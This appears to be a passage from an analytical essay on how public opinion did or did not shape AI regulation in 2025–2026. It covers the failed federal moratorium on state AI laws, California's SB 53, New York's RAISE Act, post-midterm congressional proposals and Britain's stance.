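In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. That month, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59% of voters opposed the provision. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. About half of voters said it made them less likely to support the bill. Common Sense Media was campaigning against the provision, and voters who say one provision changes their view of a huge bill may not think about it again after the poll.

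Large technology companies wanted a single national standard. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, whose own powers were at stake, wrote to Congress against a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, but abandoned it because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists. She then proposed removing the ban altogether, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted with her once he saw that he had lost, so the margin exaggerates how united senators had been.

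The clearest documented pressure came from governors and attorneys general, though campaigners also invoked public opinion. Governors and attorneys general face voters too, and may have been anticipating anger at home. Senators also had reason to fear attacks for leaving children unprotected, and some House Republicans who voted for the ban faced attack ads in 2026. The theory that officials act in anticipation of voters' reactions therefore explains this vote better than it explains Newsom's veto.

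Stopping the ban was also easier than passing a safety law, because senators only had to leave the states' existing powers alone, without agreeing on what any AI rule should require.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend better rules. Supporters of the bill were suspicious of the group because its best-known member, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill and founded a company backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Culpepper argues that handing an issue to experts, as Newsom did, tends to favour business.

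Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Wiener's office said in a press release that the bill "codifies" safety practices that several companies had already adopted voluntarily. Like the Dutch managers, the companies kept what mattered most to them, since they could still release a model without anyone's approval. But the law also made it possible to enforce promises that companies could previously have dropped, which they had not asked for.

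Public opinion on SB 53 itself is poorly documented. The closest good evidence is the joint poll on SB 1047, a stricter bill. SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047 and then the experts' report, after which Wiener took it up, and nothing in the record suggests that a poll changed anyone's mind. Newsom was widely expected to run for president and may have wanted to have signed a safety law before AI became a bigger issue, though this is speculation.

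His other decisions that autumn make it harder to credit public worry for his signing of SB 53. He vetoed a child-safety AI bill after industry groups ran ads urging people to oppose it, according to a Los Angeles Times report carried by Magzter. Americans worry more about children's safety online than about most other effects of AI, so a governor responding to public worry should have found that bill easier to sign than SB 53. He did sign other AI legislation protecting children, however, as Liebert and Harris (2025) note in *California Is Getting Its AI Act Together*.

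New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* called the final text "severely weakened". The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million in the legislature's version to $1 million. Leading the Future made Bores, the bill's author in the Assembly, its first target over the law, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. The threat did not stop the law, and no published account shows that voters' views had much influence on its passage or its weakening.

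### How officials read voters in 2026

Punchbowl News found in April 2026 that 6% of senior congressional staff put AI and data centers among voters' top three issues, while 5% chose voting rights and protecting democracy. Both parties still fight hard over voting rights, so politicians' estimates of what voters care about only partly determine which bills get written.

Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025) noted that Democrats had done little to regulate AI when they controlled Congress. In August 2026 they still had no common position. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) acknowledged that AI was not a top issue for most voters, but said politicians "tend to ignore sparks until they become fires". That month, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they agreed with Bernie Sanders that AI companies should stop building machines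 that humans can't control. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that only one answered directly.

Elected officials moved faster on data centers. By August, New York had become the first state to impose a moratorium on building them, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). A 1990 book by the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold suggests a plausible reason. According to Wikisum's summary, people are more likely to notice a policy's effects when those effects are large, soon and close to home, and when somebody draws attention to them. A nearby data center can meet all four conditions. Losing control of AI would be a far larger harm, but for most voters it is neither soon nor close to home.

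After the September warnings, members of Congress quickly put forward many proposals, which Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

| Proposal | From | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Set federal rules that override some state laws |
| Planned House bill | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) | Create a standards agency and let the government shut models down |
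| Senate framework | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Put the most powerful models under constant oversight |
| Jobs plan | Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Create public jobs for people who lose work to AI |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Prohibit superintelligence |

AI's rank among voters' priorities had barely moved, so the timing favours the theory that officials were anticipating a rise. But Democrats also expected to win Congress and needed something to propose when they did. The scientific warnings may have persuaded some of them directly. Hashim and Irwin expected none of the bills to pass in 2026.

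Some Republicans also moved away from Trump's position. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for much technology law, said in October that he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". He and Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored a bill to create one, both held safe seats, so fear of losing in November is unlikely to explain their support. Greg Abbott was in real danger of losing, which would make him better evidence of electoral pressure, but he turned against data centers in response to local anger, and this did nothing to limit what companies could train.

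Trump himself softened his position somewhat. Within weeks of his calling the alarm about AI a conspiracy, his White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence to report on the technology's risks. The approaching election may have encouraged this, as Rottinghaus's findings would predict, and a task force is also an easy way to look responsive.

After the midterms, Democrats claimed that voters had asked for AI laws. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to provide them. Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that the party's newly elected members were already preparing bills. Few people had named AI as the reason for their vote, so the claim of a mandate is somewhat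 exaggerated. It could still lead to laws, because politicians act on what they believe about voters. If both parties conclude that Republicans lost seats because of anger at AI, AI companies will face the kind of attention that Culpepper says weakens them.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicted that in early 2027 Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Hashim assumed that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Three days after the election, the count had them at 54 seats, so they would need six. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) noted that Trump could veto any bill. To override him, Democrats would need about 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican House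 members, if every Democrat voted with them. Hashim thought Trump might sign a bill, because he hates losing and might replace the advisers who had advised him badly.

### Britain

In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later it had not passed them. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published a speech in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

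British voters would probably welcome strict rules, since British respondents showed the strongest preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. But no published evidence shows that public opinion prompted Burnham's speech or his decision to put the bill second. The issue's low priority among voters would make it easy for him to wait. He could also reasonably believe that a British law would do little to control models trained in the United States and China.

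### Disclosure instead of limits

The state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which they write themselves, and to report serious incidents to the state. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised it for avoiding technical requirements and approval before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, objected to the same feature. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even if the company finds that a model already in use poses one.

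New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident but lacks the whistleblower protection found in most similar frameworks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

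This is more than a strict reading of Culpepper would lead us to expect on an issue with so little salience, and it happened without a disaster. Barnett was right that governments would start regulating AI before most voters made it a priority. Incident reports could also help with the next step by showing the public and officials failures that companies would otherwise keep quiet.

But the laws fall well short of what gradual-takeoff strategists had in mind. Barnett expected rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models, and Shulman wanted enough political support for a pause when it would matter most. At the start of December 2026, an American company could still legally train a model as powerful as it could afford, without a government test or anyone's permission.
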